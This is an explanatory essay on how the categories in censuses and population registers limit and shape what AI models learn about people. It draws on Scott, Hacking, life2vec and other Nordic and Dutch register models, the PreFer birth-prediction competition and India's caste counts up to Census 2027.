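# How state record categories shape what AI models learn about people

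## Record schemas, ontologies and what a model can learn from coded data

Governments record people in forms with fixed fields, most of which have a fixed list of answers. A census, a population register or a benefits file records a person's sex, race or caste, household and place of residence this way. These answers reach artificial intelligence (AI) models, which are programs that learn patterns from large collections of data. Developers train some models on the records themselves and others to reproduce the official answers. Language models learn from text that repeats the answers, and auditors use the same answers to check whether a model treats groups of people alike. The design of a record can therefore affect what a model represents about people, though how much depends on the model's other training data.

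Ines, an invented example, is a 34-year-old midwife. She sleeps four nights a week in a city flat she shares with two friends, and three nights in a village with her partner Daniel and his daughter, whom she has helped bring up for six years. She and Daniel are not married. Her mother belongs to a coastal minority and her father to the country's majority, and Ines counts herself as both. Her country holds a household census and keeps a population register.

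| | Household census | Population register |
|---|---|---|
| One entry describes | everyone living at an address | one person |
| Address | the city flat, where she sleeps most nights | the village house, where she last registered |
| Family | "non-relative" of the friend who heads the household | unmarried, with links to her two parents |
| Ethnic group | "Other", because she ticked two boxes | no such field, but her parents' birthplaces |
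| Work | "health worker" | "midwife" |

The census places Ines correctly for most of the week but does not show her trade or either side of her ancestry. The register shows her trade and her mother's birthplace on the coast, which is a clue to her ancestry, but it places her in the village for all seven nights. Neither form has an entry for a woman bringing up her partner's child. The census classes Daniel as a lone father. The register shows three people at one address, and a reader who noticed their ages might guess that they are a family, though Ines could also be Daniel's lodger.

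These differences come from the schema, the design of a record. A schema sets the record's unit (such as a person or a household), its fields, the answers each field allows, and the rules for correcting entries. A record category is one of the answers that a state record allows in a field, such as "Scheduled Caste" or "householder". A residual category, such as "Other", "General" or "Rest", collects everyone the field's other categories do not name. Ines was placed in a residual category because of an edit rule, a procedure a statistical office uses to change or fill in answers it treats as missing or inconsistent. Her country's census office treats two ticks as inconsistent. Another office might record both ticks or only the first.

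An ontology is the set of kinds of things that a record or a model can represent and distinguish. The census in the example can record whether a person is related to the householder, but not that a person lives in two places. A trained model also has an ontology, though nobody writes it down beforehand, and its distinctions may be finer or coarser than those on any form.

A model's ontology shows in its world model, the internal representation of how things are and how they go together that it uses to predict. The survey *World Models* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for a compact representation from which an agent, such as a robot, predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a narrower definition that suits records better. They leave actions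 aside and focus on whether a network represents the state of the world. In their account, an "observation function" turns the world into data, as a camera turns a living room into pixels. The network turns the data into internal activations, then turns the activations into an output. It contains a world model if some simple function can recover a simplified description of the world from the activations. In one of their examples, a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews had a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased.

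A schema is an observation function for people, so two further conditions in the paper matter here. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could compute the same description directly from the input, and "emergent" only if the output does not already contain it. A record category that enters a model as a code, or leaves it as a label, can usually be read from the network's internal states, so finding it there is poor evidence that the network inferred anything. The paper separately calls a world model "causal" if changing it changes the output to match. The review network met this condition, since it generated negative text when researchers fixed the unit at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

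### Legibility, classification and looping

Historians, sociologists and philosophers had described the effects of official categories well before anyone trained a model on a register. The political scientist James C. Scott called a society legible to a state when an official who has never met its members can identify, count and tax them from documents. Scott's essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010) gives an example from Connecticut, where people in Durham call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call the same road the Durham Road. These names work well for local people, but an ambulance dispatcher needs "Route 77" because there may be several Durham Roads to choose from.

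The longer case in Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is German forestry in the late eighteenth century. To estimate the timber in a sample plot, assistants walked abreast through it with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and put a matching nail in every trunk. They then subtracted the leftover nails from the starting number to get the count. In the terms above, this was a schema with one field and five categories. It had no place for fodder, medicinal bark or the villagers' grazing, though Scott grants that a forester could take in a whole forest at once only by narrowing the view in this way. Foresters then replanted the land in rows of same-age trees, often of a single species, so the forest came to resemble the tables. A French tax on doors and windows similarly changed housing, because peasants built homes with fewer openings.

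People also resist the state's categories. Russian peasants registered consolidated farms but went on working their scattered strips, so a model trained on the land register would have learned that the farms were consolidated. Scott reasons from selected historical cases, which show that a record can change what it describes or stop matching it, but not how often either happens. He observes that no institution is better placed than the state to insist on treating people according to its categories.

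In *Sorting Things Out*, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star (1999) define a classification system as "a set of boxes (metaphorical or literal)" into which people put things to do some kind of work. An ideal system sorts by consistent principles into boxes that do not overlap and together cover everything. Bowker and Star had found no working system that met these requirements and doubted that any could. Their main case, the International Classification of Diseases, mixes at least four sorting principles and admits only diseases that are statistically significant. They argue that every category favours some point of view and silences another, which they regard as unavoidable but still an ethical choice.

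Designers usually deal with an incomplete list by adding a residual category. *Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) describes this as discarding information that somebody has judged irrelevant or outside the system's scope. Residual answers include "none of the above", "don't know" and "response unidentifiable", and people end up with them because of fear, annoyance, a foreign language or a missing box. The standard list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand reserves codes ending in 99 for jobs "not elsewhere classified", and puts a job there if too few people do it. Star points out that this rule makes Prime Minister a residual occupation. In a data file, a residual code looks like any other and has its own averages, although the people under it may have nothing in common except not being in a listed category.

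The philosopher Ian Hacking went further and argued that categories change the people in them. "Counting is hungry for categories", Hacking wrote in *Biopower and the Avalanche of Printed Numbers* (1982). Nineteenth-century officials, including factory inspectors, designed occupational classes that were easy to count, and people have fallen into those classes ever since. *Making Up People* (2006), an essay Hacking wrote for the London Review of Books, describes a "looping effect" in which people change in response to being classified, so the classification may stop fitting them. Hacking's chief example is multiple personality. When psychiatrists revived the diagnosis around 1970, patients had two or three personalities. Within a decade the mean was 17, and the new symptoms had become part of the diagnosis.

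Hacking lists bureaucracy as one of ten "engines" that drive such changes. Schools use official criteria to identify children who need help, and those criteria in turn define what it is to be, for instance, autistic. But most of the essay's evidence is medical, and Hacking expects every case to be different, so it remains an open question how strongly any given census box affects the people who tick it. Where looping does occur, records from the 1980s describe people as they were under the categories of the 1980s, and a larger sample from the same years would not show what people are like under later categories.

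### Four routes from a schema into a model

Some models are trained only on codes. Each diagnosis, job or change of address in a person's file becomes a token, the smallest unit that a sequence model processes, and these codes make up the model's whole vocabulary. Researchers have built such models on the national registers of Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands. If a schema gives midwives and hospital porters the same code, and nothing else in the file separates them, the model cannot learn to tell them apart. This is the only one of the four routes that sets a hard limit on what a model can learn, while the other three influence it to varying degrees.

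Codes can also serve as training labels, as when a developer trains a model to sort photographs or job applications into official categories. The schema then fixes the answers the model can give, but it doesn't remove detail from the input. A letter from Ines could still mention midwifery, the village and Daniel's daughter. Training favors distinctions that help the model predict the label. Other distinctions may fade or survive inside the model, and the list of labels does not determine which.

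Record categories also reach models by a third route, through text. Language models are trained on laws, official statistics, news reports that quote the statistics, and sometimes text about synthetic people drawn from census tables. All of this repeats the categories in their official wording. The training text also includes novels, memoirs and arguments about the categories, in which people describe themselves in words that appear on no official form. The schema presumably has the most influence when nearly all the text about a group is official, but confirming this would take an experiment on a particular model.

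Auditors use record categories to divide people into groups and compare a model's errors across them. Most techniques for measuring fairness need such groups. In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) trace the usual choice of groups to legal standards built on "census-like data". Organisations often lack this data, for legal reasons or because asking customers for it looks suspicious. Many then use a second model to guess each person's category, which adds its own errors.

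Auditors seldom examine where the categories in their data came from. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2019) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. An analysis found that it wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones. The analysts took each defendant's race from the Broward County Sheriff's Office, which had marked 343 cases "Other". Participants in the long dispute that followed largely ignored how the office had decided which race to record.

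An audit changes the model only if developers act on the result, but it determines which gaps between groups people can see. If a system wrongly rejects 2% of one group and 18% of another of equal size, and the schema puts both under one code, the audit will show a single error rate of 10%.

### The limit on a model that sees only the record

A theorem from information theory makes the hard limit exact. Let x be a person's circumstances and g(x) the record that the schema makes of them, and let m be whatever a trained model computes from that record, whether an internal representation or a prediction. The three form a chain:

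x → g(x) → m

Mathematicians call this a Markov chain. As lecture notes from TTIC (2025), the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, explain, each step draws only on the step before it and makes no use of the earlier history. The model has the record and no other access to the person. Write I(A; B) for mutual information, the average amount by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A. The data processing inequality then states:

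I(x; m) ≤ I(x; g(x))

The model's output can carry no more information about the person than the record does. Yao Xie's lecture slides for a Duke University course state, "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". The output carries as much information about the person as the record when processing discards nothing relevant to that person. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare show that applying a function to data never adds information, and that a one-to-one function loses none. A statistical office can therefore rename its categories one for one without losing information, but merging two of them may permanently lose information.

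Suppose that groups A and B are equally large, and that 90% of A and 10% of B move house within a year. If the schema records the groups separately, the best rule is to predict that everyone in A will move and no one in B will, which is right for 90% of people. If the schema instead puts both groups under one code and records nothing else, 50% of the people under that code move, and every rule is right half the time. One bit is the information needed to settle an even yes-or-no question. The separate codes carry about 0.53 bits about whether a person will move, and the merged code carries none.

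Neither a larger model nor one trained on more records of the same design would do better. Even a model that had learned from other sources that the code covers two groups, and had learned both rates exactly, would still be at 50%, because the record does not show which group a given person belongs to.

The result depends heavily on the condition "nothing else", which real records rarely satisfy. The inequality applies to the whole record, and a further field can only add information or leave it unchanged, as the notes on MIT OpenCourseWare also prove. Suppose the merged record includes a district, 80% of A live in the north and 80% of B in the south, and within each group people move at the same rate in both districts. Predicting a move for everyone in the north is then right for 74% of people there (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%). This one field recovers 24 of the 40 percentage points lost in the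 merger. Several such fields, perhaps occupation, school and parents' birthplace, could bring the figure close to 90%.

A model can learn a distinction that its schema omits, and this has happened in working systems. Benthall and Haynes note that COMPAS did not take race as an input, yet its results followed racial lines because other information about defendants correlated with race. Facebook did not collect users' race, but it inferred "ethnic affinity" groups from the pages and posts they engaged with and offered those groups to advertisers.

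Recovery through other fields causes errors that the overall accuracy doesn't show. In the example with districts, the model predicts correctly for nine in ten members of A in the north but wrongly for nine in ten members of A in the south, whom it treats as if they belonged to B. With separate codes, it would have predicted correctly for nine in ten members of A in both the north and the south.

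## Models trained on the national registers of Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands

The registers of Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands cover everyone who lives there, and models trained on them predict events such as a house move, a birth or an early death. Some use the registers' codes directly, while others use the same records rewritten as ordinary sentences, which lets a language model apply what it has learned elsewhere.

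life2vec, a Danish model from 2023, works on codes and shows most clearly what a record can teach by itself. Its developers trained it from scratch, so nothing in it comes from novels, news or websites. It is tiny by present standards, with 8.4 million adjustable parameters. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) described it in a preprint, *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, and a journal published a revised version under the same title, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024).

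### How a life becomes a sequence of codes

The training data come from two registers and cover 2008 to 2015. The Labour Market Account has an entry for each taxable income a resident receives, including pensions and state scholarships. The National Patient Registry has an entry for each contact with a hospital.

Savcisens and colleagues turned every entry into a short "sentence" of tokens. The supplement to the journal version, *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), gives the example of a 28-year-old manager at a bank in the town of Køge who receives a salary on 20 May 2008. The entry becomes four tokens: banking, Køge, 95th income percentile, manager. It is accompanied by the person's age and the date, written as 140 days after 1 January 2008. A hospital entry becomes two or three tokens, for the diagnosis, the type of patient and the urgency. Each sequence starts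 with a background sentence giving the person's sex, country of origin, and month and year of birth. The other sentences follow in date order, and a sequence longer than 2,560 tokens loses its earliest events.

The whole vocabulary has 2,043 tokens. These are some of the fields they come from:

| Field | Number of categories | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 704 | international disease classification, shortened |
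| Job | 359 | international classification of occupations |
| Industry | 290 | Danish industry classification |
| Income | 100 | percentiles |
| Municipality | 97 | Danish municipality codes |
| Sex | 2 | male, female |
| Country of origin | 2 | Denmark, Rest |

Most of these categories are official, but the researchers created some of their own. The disease classification distinguishes about 69,000 diseases, but they kept only the first three characters of each code, so one of the resulting categories covers any injury to a muscle or tendon of the lower leg. They also reduced country of origin to "Denmark or Rest", so a person from Sweden and a person from Somalia get the same token. The field's name implies that the register lists countries, so the researchers probably discarded detail that officials had recorded. By the data processing inequality, life2vec can recover that detail only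 to the extent that a person's job, income or municipality reveals it.

life2vec's records have no entry for a marriage, a partner or a child. A birth appears as a hospital diagnosis in the mother's sequence, but not in the father's health records. If Ines lived in Denmark, her sequence would show her as a midwife registered in a village, but it would not show Daniel or his daughter.

Training began with two tasks. In one, the researchers picked 30% of the tokens in a sequence, hid most of them, and had the model predict the originals from the rest. If the hidden token is the bank manager's income, the model has to learn that an income belongs there, and then which income suits a 28-year-old manager at a bank in Køge. In the other, they rearranged the events in a tenth of cases, either by reversing the whole sequence or by swapping random pairs, and the model had to recognise whether the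 order was genuine.

They then trained the model further to predict who would die in the four years from January 2016, among 2.3 million people aged 35 to 65. Their main score is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, corrected for people who emigrated or disappeared from the registers. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. life2vec scored 0.413. A recurrent neural network, an older design for sequences, scored 0.369 on the same data, and a model based only on age and sex scored 0.059. life2vec's lead over the recurrent network was smaller in balanced accuracy, which gives deaths and survivals equal weight. life2vec reached 79% and the recurrent network 78%.

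The researchers also retrained life2vec without the fields for industry, type of employer, occupation and employment status, and its score fell from 0.413 to 0.375. Removing these four fields lowered the score nearly as much as replacing life2vec with the older network. This result directly measures how a record's design affects a model, but only for whole fields. The researchers did not test the effect of coarse categories within a field, for example by training a version that kept every country of origin.

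### Structure from the form and structure from people's lives

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a token, a text or a person. Each token's embedding in life2vec has 280 numbers, and Savcisens and colleagues compared these embeddings to find which tokens the model treats as similar.

Incomes, birth years, diagnoses, jobs and municipalities mostly lie in separate regions of the token map. Within these regions, the 100 incomes form a line from lowest to highest, and the nearest neighbours of the birth year 1963 are 1962 and 1964. Stomach cancer lies close to lung and colon cancer, which belong to the same chapter of the disease classification. Jobs form clusters that roughly match the main groups of the occupational classification, most clearly for managers, professionals, technicians and elementary occupations.

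None of this structure was visible in the tokens, which entered the model as arbitrary strings. Before training, the 59th income percentile was no closer to the 60th than to the town of Køge, and the model had no information that the codes for two cancers began with the same letter. It must have learned the structure from the sequences, which have regularities both in the form that every entry follows and in the lives that the entries describe.

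The separate regions probably result mostly from the format of the records. A salary entry has one field for income and another for municipality, so an income can always be replaced by another income but never by a municipality. A model that fills in hidden tokens has to learn this. It would learn it equally well if someone shuffled all the incomes at random among the Danish population, because every entry would still have an income in the income field.

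Such a shuffle would remove the order of the incomes, which depends on facts about people. For instance, someone in the 59th percentile this month is usually close to it next month, and works in much the same jobs as people in the 60th. This conclusion is inferred from how the training works, and nobody has tested it by training a copy of life2vec on shuffled records.

Every event comes with the person's age and the date, and subtracting the age from the date gives the birth year to within a year. The model could therefore have put the birth years in order by arithmetic, without learning how the lives of different generations differ.

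life2vec's clusters of diagnoses and jobs match the chapters and main groups of the official classifications, but the model can't have copied these groupings because it had no access to them. The match means that the officials who drew up the classifications had grouped together codes that also occur in similar lives. The model did take its smallest units from the classifications. It could place stomach cancer near colon cancer, but it could not divide stomach cancer into the kinds that the shortened codes had merged.

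Some tokens have neighbours from another part of the classification. The code for cardiac implants is in a different chapter from heart disease, yet its neighbours are heart failure and other heart conditions. The nearest neighbours of travel attendants are travel consultants, who belong to another main group of occupations, and then the aviation industry, which is not an occupation. Tobacco shops come next, which is harder to explain. Neither the form nor the official hierarchy would produce such pairs, so they are the best evidence that life2vec learned, from people's records, relations that the classifications do not contain. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often neighbours cross an official boundary.

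To check that the map was not an accident, the researchers trained three models on separate parts of the population, each from a different random start. Distances between tokens in any two of these models correlated at about 0.66, compared with roughly zero for random or scrambled embeddings. Models trained on narrower age groups, or only on 2008 to 2011, agreed about as well with the original. The structure is therefore stable, but all of these models learned from entries in the same format, so their agreement does not show how much of the structure comes from the format and how much from people's lives.

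### Directions for sex, origin and occupation

life2vec also produces an embedding of each person, which depends on the outcome it is predicting. An embedding made to predict death would look very different from one made to predict a house move. To interpret the mortality embeddings, Savcisens and colleagues used concept directions. A concept direction is a direction in a model's internal space that separates examples with a label from examples without it.

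To find the direction for "male", the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the embeddings of 3,000 men from those of 5,000 women. The classifier draws a flat boundary between the two groups, and the concept direction is at right angles to it. They then calculated how the predicted chance of death for each of 10,000 other people would change if that person's embedding moved slightly in that direction. They repeated the classification 1,000 times on resampled data and compared the results with directions for randomly chosen groups.

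A step towards "male", "skilled worker" or a mental or behavioural diagnosis moved the prediction towards death, while a step towards "manager" or "high income" moved it towards survival. The preprint also used origin as a label, which gives a direction from Denmark to the rest of the world.

Sex is one of life2vec's input tokens, so finding a direction for it does not show that the model inferred anything. The direction's effect on the prediction is more informative, but it does not isolate sex. The men and women in the sample also differ in their jobs, pay and diagnoses, and the direction may include those differences. This problem is common to probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activations to test whether they can identify a labelled property.

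The method also depends on labels, which in this case came from the registers. Researchers can look for a direction between "Denmark" and "Rest" because the data contain that distinction, but they could not use these data to look for one between Swedish and Somali migrants. The check for unequal errors had the same problem. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* reports a large difference in performance between people born in Denmark and people born elsewhere, possibly because the groups differ so much in size. Because everyone born elsewhere had the same code, the researchers could not tell whether the difference affected all migrants or only some.

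The sex labels in the training data are more consistent than the records of the whole population because of how the researchers chose people. Everyone had to be alive and living in Denmark at the end of 2015, be aged 25 to 70, and have at least 12 labour entries for that year. They also had to have "consistent sex and birthday attributes" for as long as they had been resident. This last condition excludes anyone whose registered sex changed, through a legal change or the correction of a mistake, and anyone whose date of birth was amended, as might happen to a migrant who arrived without papers.

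The researchers thus treated a changed sex entry as a fault in the data. They removed the person, whereas a statistical office with an edit rule would have altered the entry. They report that 3,252,086 people met all the conditions, but not how many failed this one. The number is probably too small to affect the mortality score much, but the filter means that nobody in life2vec's data changes sex, although people do change jobs, towns and incomes. Dropping the filter would not be enough to fix this, because the format gives sex only once, in an undated background sentence.

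### Registers rewritten as text

life2vec's records covered only eight years, so its developers did not have to deal with changes in the codes. Over longer periods statistical offices revise them. Sweden revised its industry classification in 2007, in the middle of the years 2001 to 2013 that Stark, Sopasakis and colleagues (2025) studied in *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility*.

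The revision merged some industry categories and split others. Network operation, radio and television broadcast operation, and cable television operation were merged into "wired telecommunications activities". The category for recycling metal waste and scrap was split into four: dismantling car wrecks, dismantling electrical equipment, dismantling other wrecks, and recovering sorted materials. For a model like life2vec, a new code is an arbitrary string. A scrap dealer whose work had not changed would have an unfamiliar token, and the model would need many examples to learn how it related to the old one.

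To avoid arbitrary strings, Stark and colleagues replaced every code with its description from the official list for that year. They then joined the descriptions into sentences, such as "In 2006 the person moves from Halmstad to Göteborg." Each person's text starts with a profile and continues with the changes in each year. They did this for 6.99 million people and trained several models to predict who would move to another municipality between 2013 and 2017, as 13.6% did.

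The three models had similar balanced accuracy, at 73.2% for a simple model that counted words and word pairs, 73.9% for a convolutional network, and 73.2% for Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained language model. Qwen was better at ranking the likely movers, scoring 0.467 against 0.409 for the word-count model on a measure where guessing would score 0.136. The convolutional network's accuracy fell to 70.0% when it had only the opening profiles and not the yearly events.

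These scores show that text is a workable format for long records. It is unclear whether text also solves the problem of revised codes, because Stark and colleagues did not train a comparison model on raw codes or report separate results for people in the affected industries.

Ordinary language probably solves part of the problem. Where the revision split a category, the wording can help a pretrained model connect the new categories, since it has probably learned that recycling scrap metal and dismantling car wrecks are related. The wording then partly serves as a crosswalk, a table that translates an old set of categories into a new one. Where the revision merged categories, the new wording cannot restore the distinction, though the earlier years of someone's text may preserve it. The texts also record changes of industry, so a new description of the same industry could look like a new job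 unless the researchers corrected for it.

A category's wording can also influence a language model, which already associates "wired telecommunications" with cables and telephones, although some people under that code work in broadcasting. A model given only the code has to learn about the industry from data on the people in it.

In *The Book of Life approach*, Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) chose the wording in a separate step. They turned Dutch register entries into more than 100 million "books of life", texts of about three pages each that cover four million people. Tables called parsing dictionaries replace the codes with phrases. For example, the raw entry "gbageslacht: 1" becomes "Sex at birth: Male". "Geslacht" is the Dutch word for sex, so "at birth" comes from the dictionary. If the register replaces this entry when a person changes legal sex, the phrase will be false for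 that person even though the code is correct.

The books can keep details that a conventional table discards. Dutch registers give the start and end of every period a person has spent in a household, but a table that other researchers prepared from them kept only each person's type of household at the end of 2019 and 2020. A book can record who lived with whom and between which dates, and can include facts about the other people. Rewriting entries as text need not lose any information, although the researchers limited each book to about 1,000 tokens to save computing time. Verhagen and colleagues point out that such records are unlikely to include illegal behaviour and contain nothing about subjective experience. They call the approach a proof of concept.

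A language model's general knowledge can help a lot when there are few records to learn from. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) wrote out the lives of 65,606 people in words, using data from a German survey panel rather than a register, and fine-tuned a language model with 24 billion parameters on the text. The model correctly predicted both the next event in a person's life and the age at which it would happen 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for the best conventional method, an ensemble of decision trees. Most of the gain was in timing, as the scores for the type of event alone were 61.6% and 58.2%.

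The drawback is that it is hard to tell where the model's knowledge came from. It estimated that women's earnings dropped when they had a child, while men's continued to rise. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that patterns like the income gap between men and women might come from the German data or from stereotypes in the language model's original training text. If life2vec associates being male with an early death, by contrast, it can only have learned this from Danish records. One could investigate the source of the German model's patterns by replacing "male" and "female" with arbitrary codes and training it again, though words such as "nurse" would still carry some of the same associations.

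Rules for preparing data can also affect what a model learns about people's lives. Liu and colleagues included only people recorded as male or female. They assigned retirement at 67, the statutory age, to everyone without a record of early retirement. When their model predicts that someone will retire at 67, it may be repeating this rule rather than using information about that person's life.

### Predicting births from registers and from a survey

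The Dutch competition PreFer (Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands) tested codes, text and conventional tables on the same task, and also compared registers with a survey. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) set out the plan. The registers cover the life courses of the entire population, while the LISS panel, a long-running survey of a random sample, asks about many factors that earlier research had linked to having children.

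*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition in which teams used data up to the end of 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. In the survey part, 41 teams submitted 69 models, with data on 987 people with known outcomes available for training. In the register part, 12 teams submitted 11 models, with data on about four million people available. The organisers scored the models by F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted.

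The best register model, an ensemble of decision trees working on tables, had an F1 of 0.59. It identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of its predicted births happened. A model of the life2vec type and a language model fine-tuned on written life histories both scored 0.57. Rewriting the records as text therefore gave no visible advantage on this task, although a single submission of each kind is weak evidence about the formats. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child.

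The best survey model scored 0.76, but this is not directly comparable with the register score of 0.59. F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common, and 22% of the survey sample had a child, against 15% of the register population. Sivak and colleagues first corrected for this by using the registers to fill in missing outcomes in the survey's training data, which lowered the share with a new child to 15% and the score to 0.68. They then removed some of the parents from the test group so that its share also matched the registers, and the score fell to 0.63. The margin of error on 0.63, from 0.56 to 0.69, includes the register score.

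Sivak and colleagues got firmer evidence by testing the best register model and the best survey model on the same people. They used the survey's test group, whose members can be linked to their register entries. The survey model predicted better, although it was trained on a tiny fraction as many people. The register model's mean squared error was higher by 0.03, with a margin from 0.01 to 0.05.

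Leakage, in which information about the outcome gets into the data that models use to predict it, may have given the register data an unfair advantage. Statistics Netherlands uses a special method to identify couples who live together without registering as partners, and the organisers named this method as a possible source of leakage. An entry that looks like a fact about a household may therefore be the office's inference, and a model trained on the entry can learn from that inference.

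Much of the survey's lead came from asking people whether and when they intended to have a child. A simple model using only this answer scored 0.64 on the uncorrected survey data, and just 38% of the submitted models beat it. When the organisers retrained two strong models without the answer, performance dropped substantially, so the rest of the survey could not make up for it, at least with a sample this small. Registers do not record intentions. They do record ages, partners, existing children and incomes, which offer clues to what people intend, but evidently not enough to replace asking them.

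More records of the same kind would probably not close the gap, because the best register model improved very little once it had about 100,000 people to learn from. The record may lack something important, but chance could produce the same pattern, since two couples who want a child equally may wait very different times for one. Sivak and colleagues simulated conception, pregnancy loss and failed contraception to estimate how well any model could do. For the register data, they estimated a maximum F1 between 0.88 and 0.96, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. These kinds of chance therefore explain only part of the shortfall from a perfect score. The score of 0.59 also doesn't show the limit of what could be predicted from the Dutch state's records, because the organisers left out medical treatments, prescriptions and healthcare costs as too sensitive.

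The best survey model's score rose from 0.63 to 0.68 when the organisers gave it the register model's prediction for each person as an extra input. Further experiments suggested that the registers helped because they have fields that the survey does not, and because their size lets a model learn some patterns more reliably.

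## Caste in India's censuses and in language models

India's official caste categories are much broader than the job codes in a Danish register, which describe something the holder would recognise, such as being a midwife. The caste categories group hundreds of castes together so that the state can apply quotas, and two people in the same category may belong to communities that rarely intermarry. Language models learn about caste mostly from text, which contains both the official categories and the names people use for themselves, so a model could learn either or both.

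A caste, or jati, is a community that people are born into and usually marry within. Many castes have a traditional occupation. People rank castes, though the order varies from place to place. Hindu texts describe a simpler scheme of four varnas: Brahmins (priests), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (merchants) and Shudras (labourers and artisans). The communities now called Dalits, whom other castes treated as untouchable, are outside this scheme.

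The Indian state uses its own categories for quotas, which Indians call reservation. Scheduled Castes (SC) are mostly Dalit communities, and Scheduled Tribes (ST) are indigenous communities. Other Backward Classes (OBC) are other communities that governments have judged socially and educationally disadvantaged. Everyone else is classed as "General".

### From the colonial count to the 2011 survey

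British officials recorded caste in India's censuses from the 1870s. People gave thousands of different caste names, and officials tried to put them in order. For the 1901 census, the commissioner, Herbert Risley, told provincial officials to rank castes by their standing in local opinion. Caste associations responded by petitioning for a higher rank or a more prestigious name. Bengal's officials received about 55 kilograms of petitions for the 1911 census.

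The 1931 census counted 4,147 castes and was the last to count everyone by caste. Bhardwaj (2026) explains in *Is Caste Census Only In Name?* that the censuses after independence asked only about Scheduled Caste and Scheduled Tribe status. A Brahmin landowner and a barber whose caste later gained Other Backward Class status therefore gave the same answer, "neither".

In 2011 the government tried to count every caste again, in the Socio-Economic and Caste Census, which was separate from the main census. Enumerators wrote down whatever caste people named. The government told the Supreme Court in 2021 that the answers included about 4.6 million different names, and it has not published the caste results.

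Ranjan (2026), in *Census 2027*, quotes Pronab Sen, a former chief statistician, as saying that India has over 4 million castes and sub-castes. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, give a figure of over 3,000, which is much closer to the 1931 count. India can't have gained millions of castes in 80 years, so most of the 4.6 million names must be alternative spellings, surnames, clans and local synonyms.

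The state of Bihar avoided this problem in its own survey by having enumerators choose from a closed list of just over 200 numbered castes. In 2023 the state reported that about 63% of its people belonged to backward classes and 15.5% to unreserved castes. But the list also gave transgender people a caste code, as if they were a community that people are born into, and activists challenged this in court.

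### Whether the census made caste rigid

Historians disagree about how much the colonial count changed caste itself. The anthropologist Bernard Cohn argued in *The Census, Social Structure and Objectification in South Asia* (1987) that the census made Indians look at their own customs from the outside. To answer an enumerator, people had to decide which caste they belonged to and what to call it. They could then compare it with others and organise around it. In *Castes of Mind* (2001), the historian Nicholas Dirks accepted that caste was older than British rule, but argued that it had been one loyalty among several, such as sect and region, until colonial rule made it the main way of describing Indian society. The petitions fit this account, and they look like a case of Hacking's looping effect.

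The historian Sumit Guha and other critics reply that caste divisions were already in force. Indian rulers had counted and taxed households by caste before the British did, and local communities punished people who married or ate with the wrong caste. A census taken every ten years seems a weak explanation for rules that families enforced daily.

The two sides are partly explaining different things. Guha's evidence is strongest on local boundaries, such as who could marry whom. The petitions were about names and ranks across whole provinces, and the census clearly had an effect there, because the petitioners were writing to its officials. The census's effect on the many people who never petitioned is much harder to know.

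Census officials wrote much of the older English literature on caste. A language model trained on that literature may have learned the census's version of a caste's name, rank and occupation, even from texts that never mention a modern reservation category.

### Why "OBC" and "General" are not castes

*The OBC conundrum in India's Census 2027* (Sharma, 2026) describes OBC as an administrative category that comes from the Constitution. The relevant articles refer to backward "classes of citizens" rather than castes. When the Constituent Assembly debated the wording, member T. T. Krishnamachari asked whether backwardness was a matter of income, education or birth. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the drafting committee, answered that local governments would identify the backward communities.

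Governments now use lists to assign castes to categories. The National Commission for Backward Classes keeps a central list for each state, and the states keep lists of their own. A caste's category can depend on the state. Dhobis, whose traditional work is washing clothes, would call themselves Dhobis in both Uttar Pradesh and Maharashtra, but they are a Scheduled Caste in Uttar Pradesh and an Other Backward Class (OBC) in Maharashtra.

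"General" is a residual category. It includes Brahmins and wealthy merchant castes, but also poor communities that no government has listed, and many Muslims and Christians. When a government adds a caste to the OBC list, "General" shrinks, although nothing about the people has changed.

### The open question in Census 2027

On 14 August 2026 the government notified 40 questions for Census 2027, and question 10 reads "Scheduled Caste (SC)/Scheduled Tribe (ST)/Caste". People who are neither SC nor ST name their own caste or sub-caste, and the enumerator records the answer word for word. This is the first full caste count in a census since 1931. The Pioneer's *Census 2027 to collect caste details for first time* (2026) leaves out the caste counts in the British censuses.

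Critics of the open question disagree about what should replace it. Jairam Ramesh, a leader of the opposition Congress party, had expected each state to have a list of named castes, as in the surveys in Bihar and Telangana. Such lists would record castes in standard spellings. Sen would prefer a single column with only the official groupings as answers (SC, ST, OBC and Others), which could not show how many Brahmins or Dhobis there are.

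Sen argues for a closed list because statisticians could tabulate the answers, whereas they could not sort the 2011 answers into meaningful numbers. Baudh (2026), in *Census 2027 will count caste*, also argues that the new data will be unusable. Baudh expects people in the OBC and General categories to remain unseen, although the caste count was revived to make them visible.

The argument against a closed list is that India has no single national list of castes, as Sharma points out, so any list would put people whose community it left out into a residual category. An open question also keeps more information. An office can work out the reservation category from a caste name and a state, and do so again if the official lists change, but it can't recover the caste name from "OBC".

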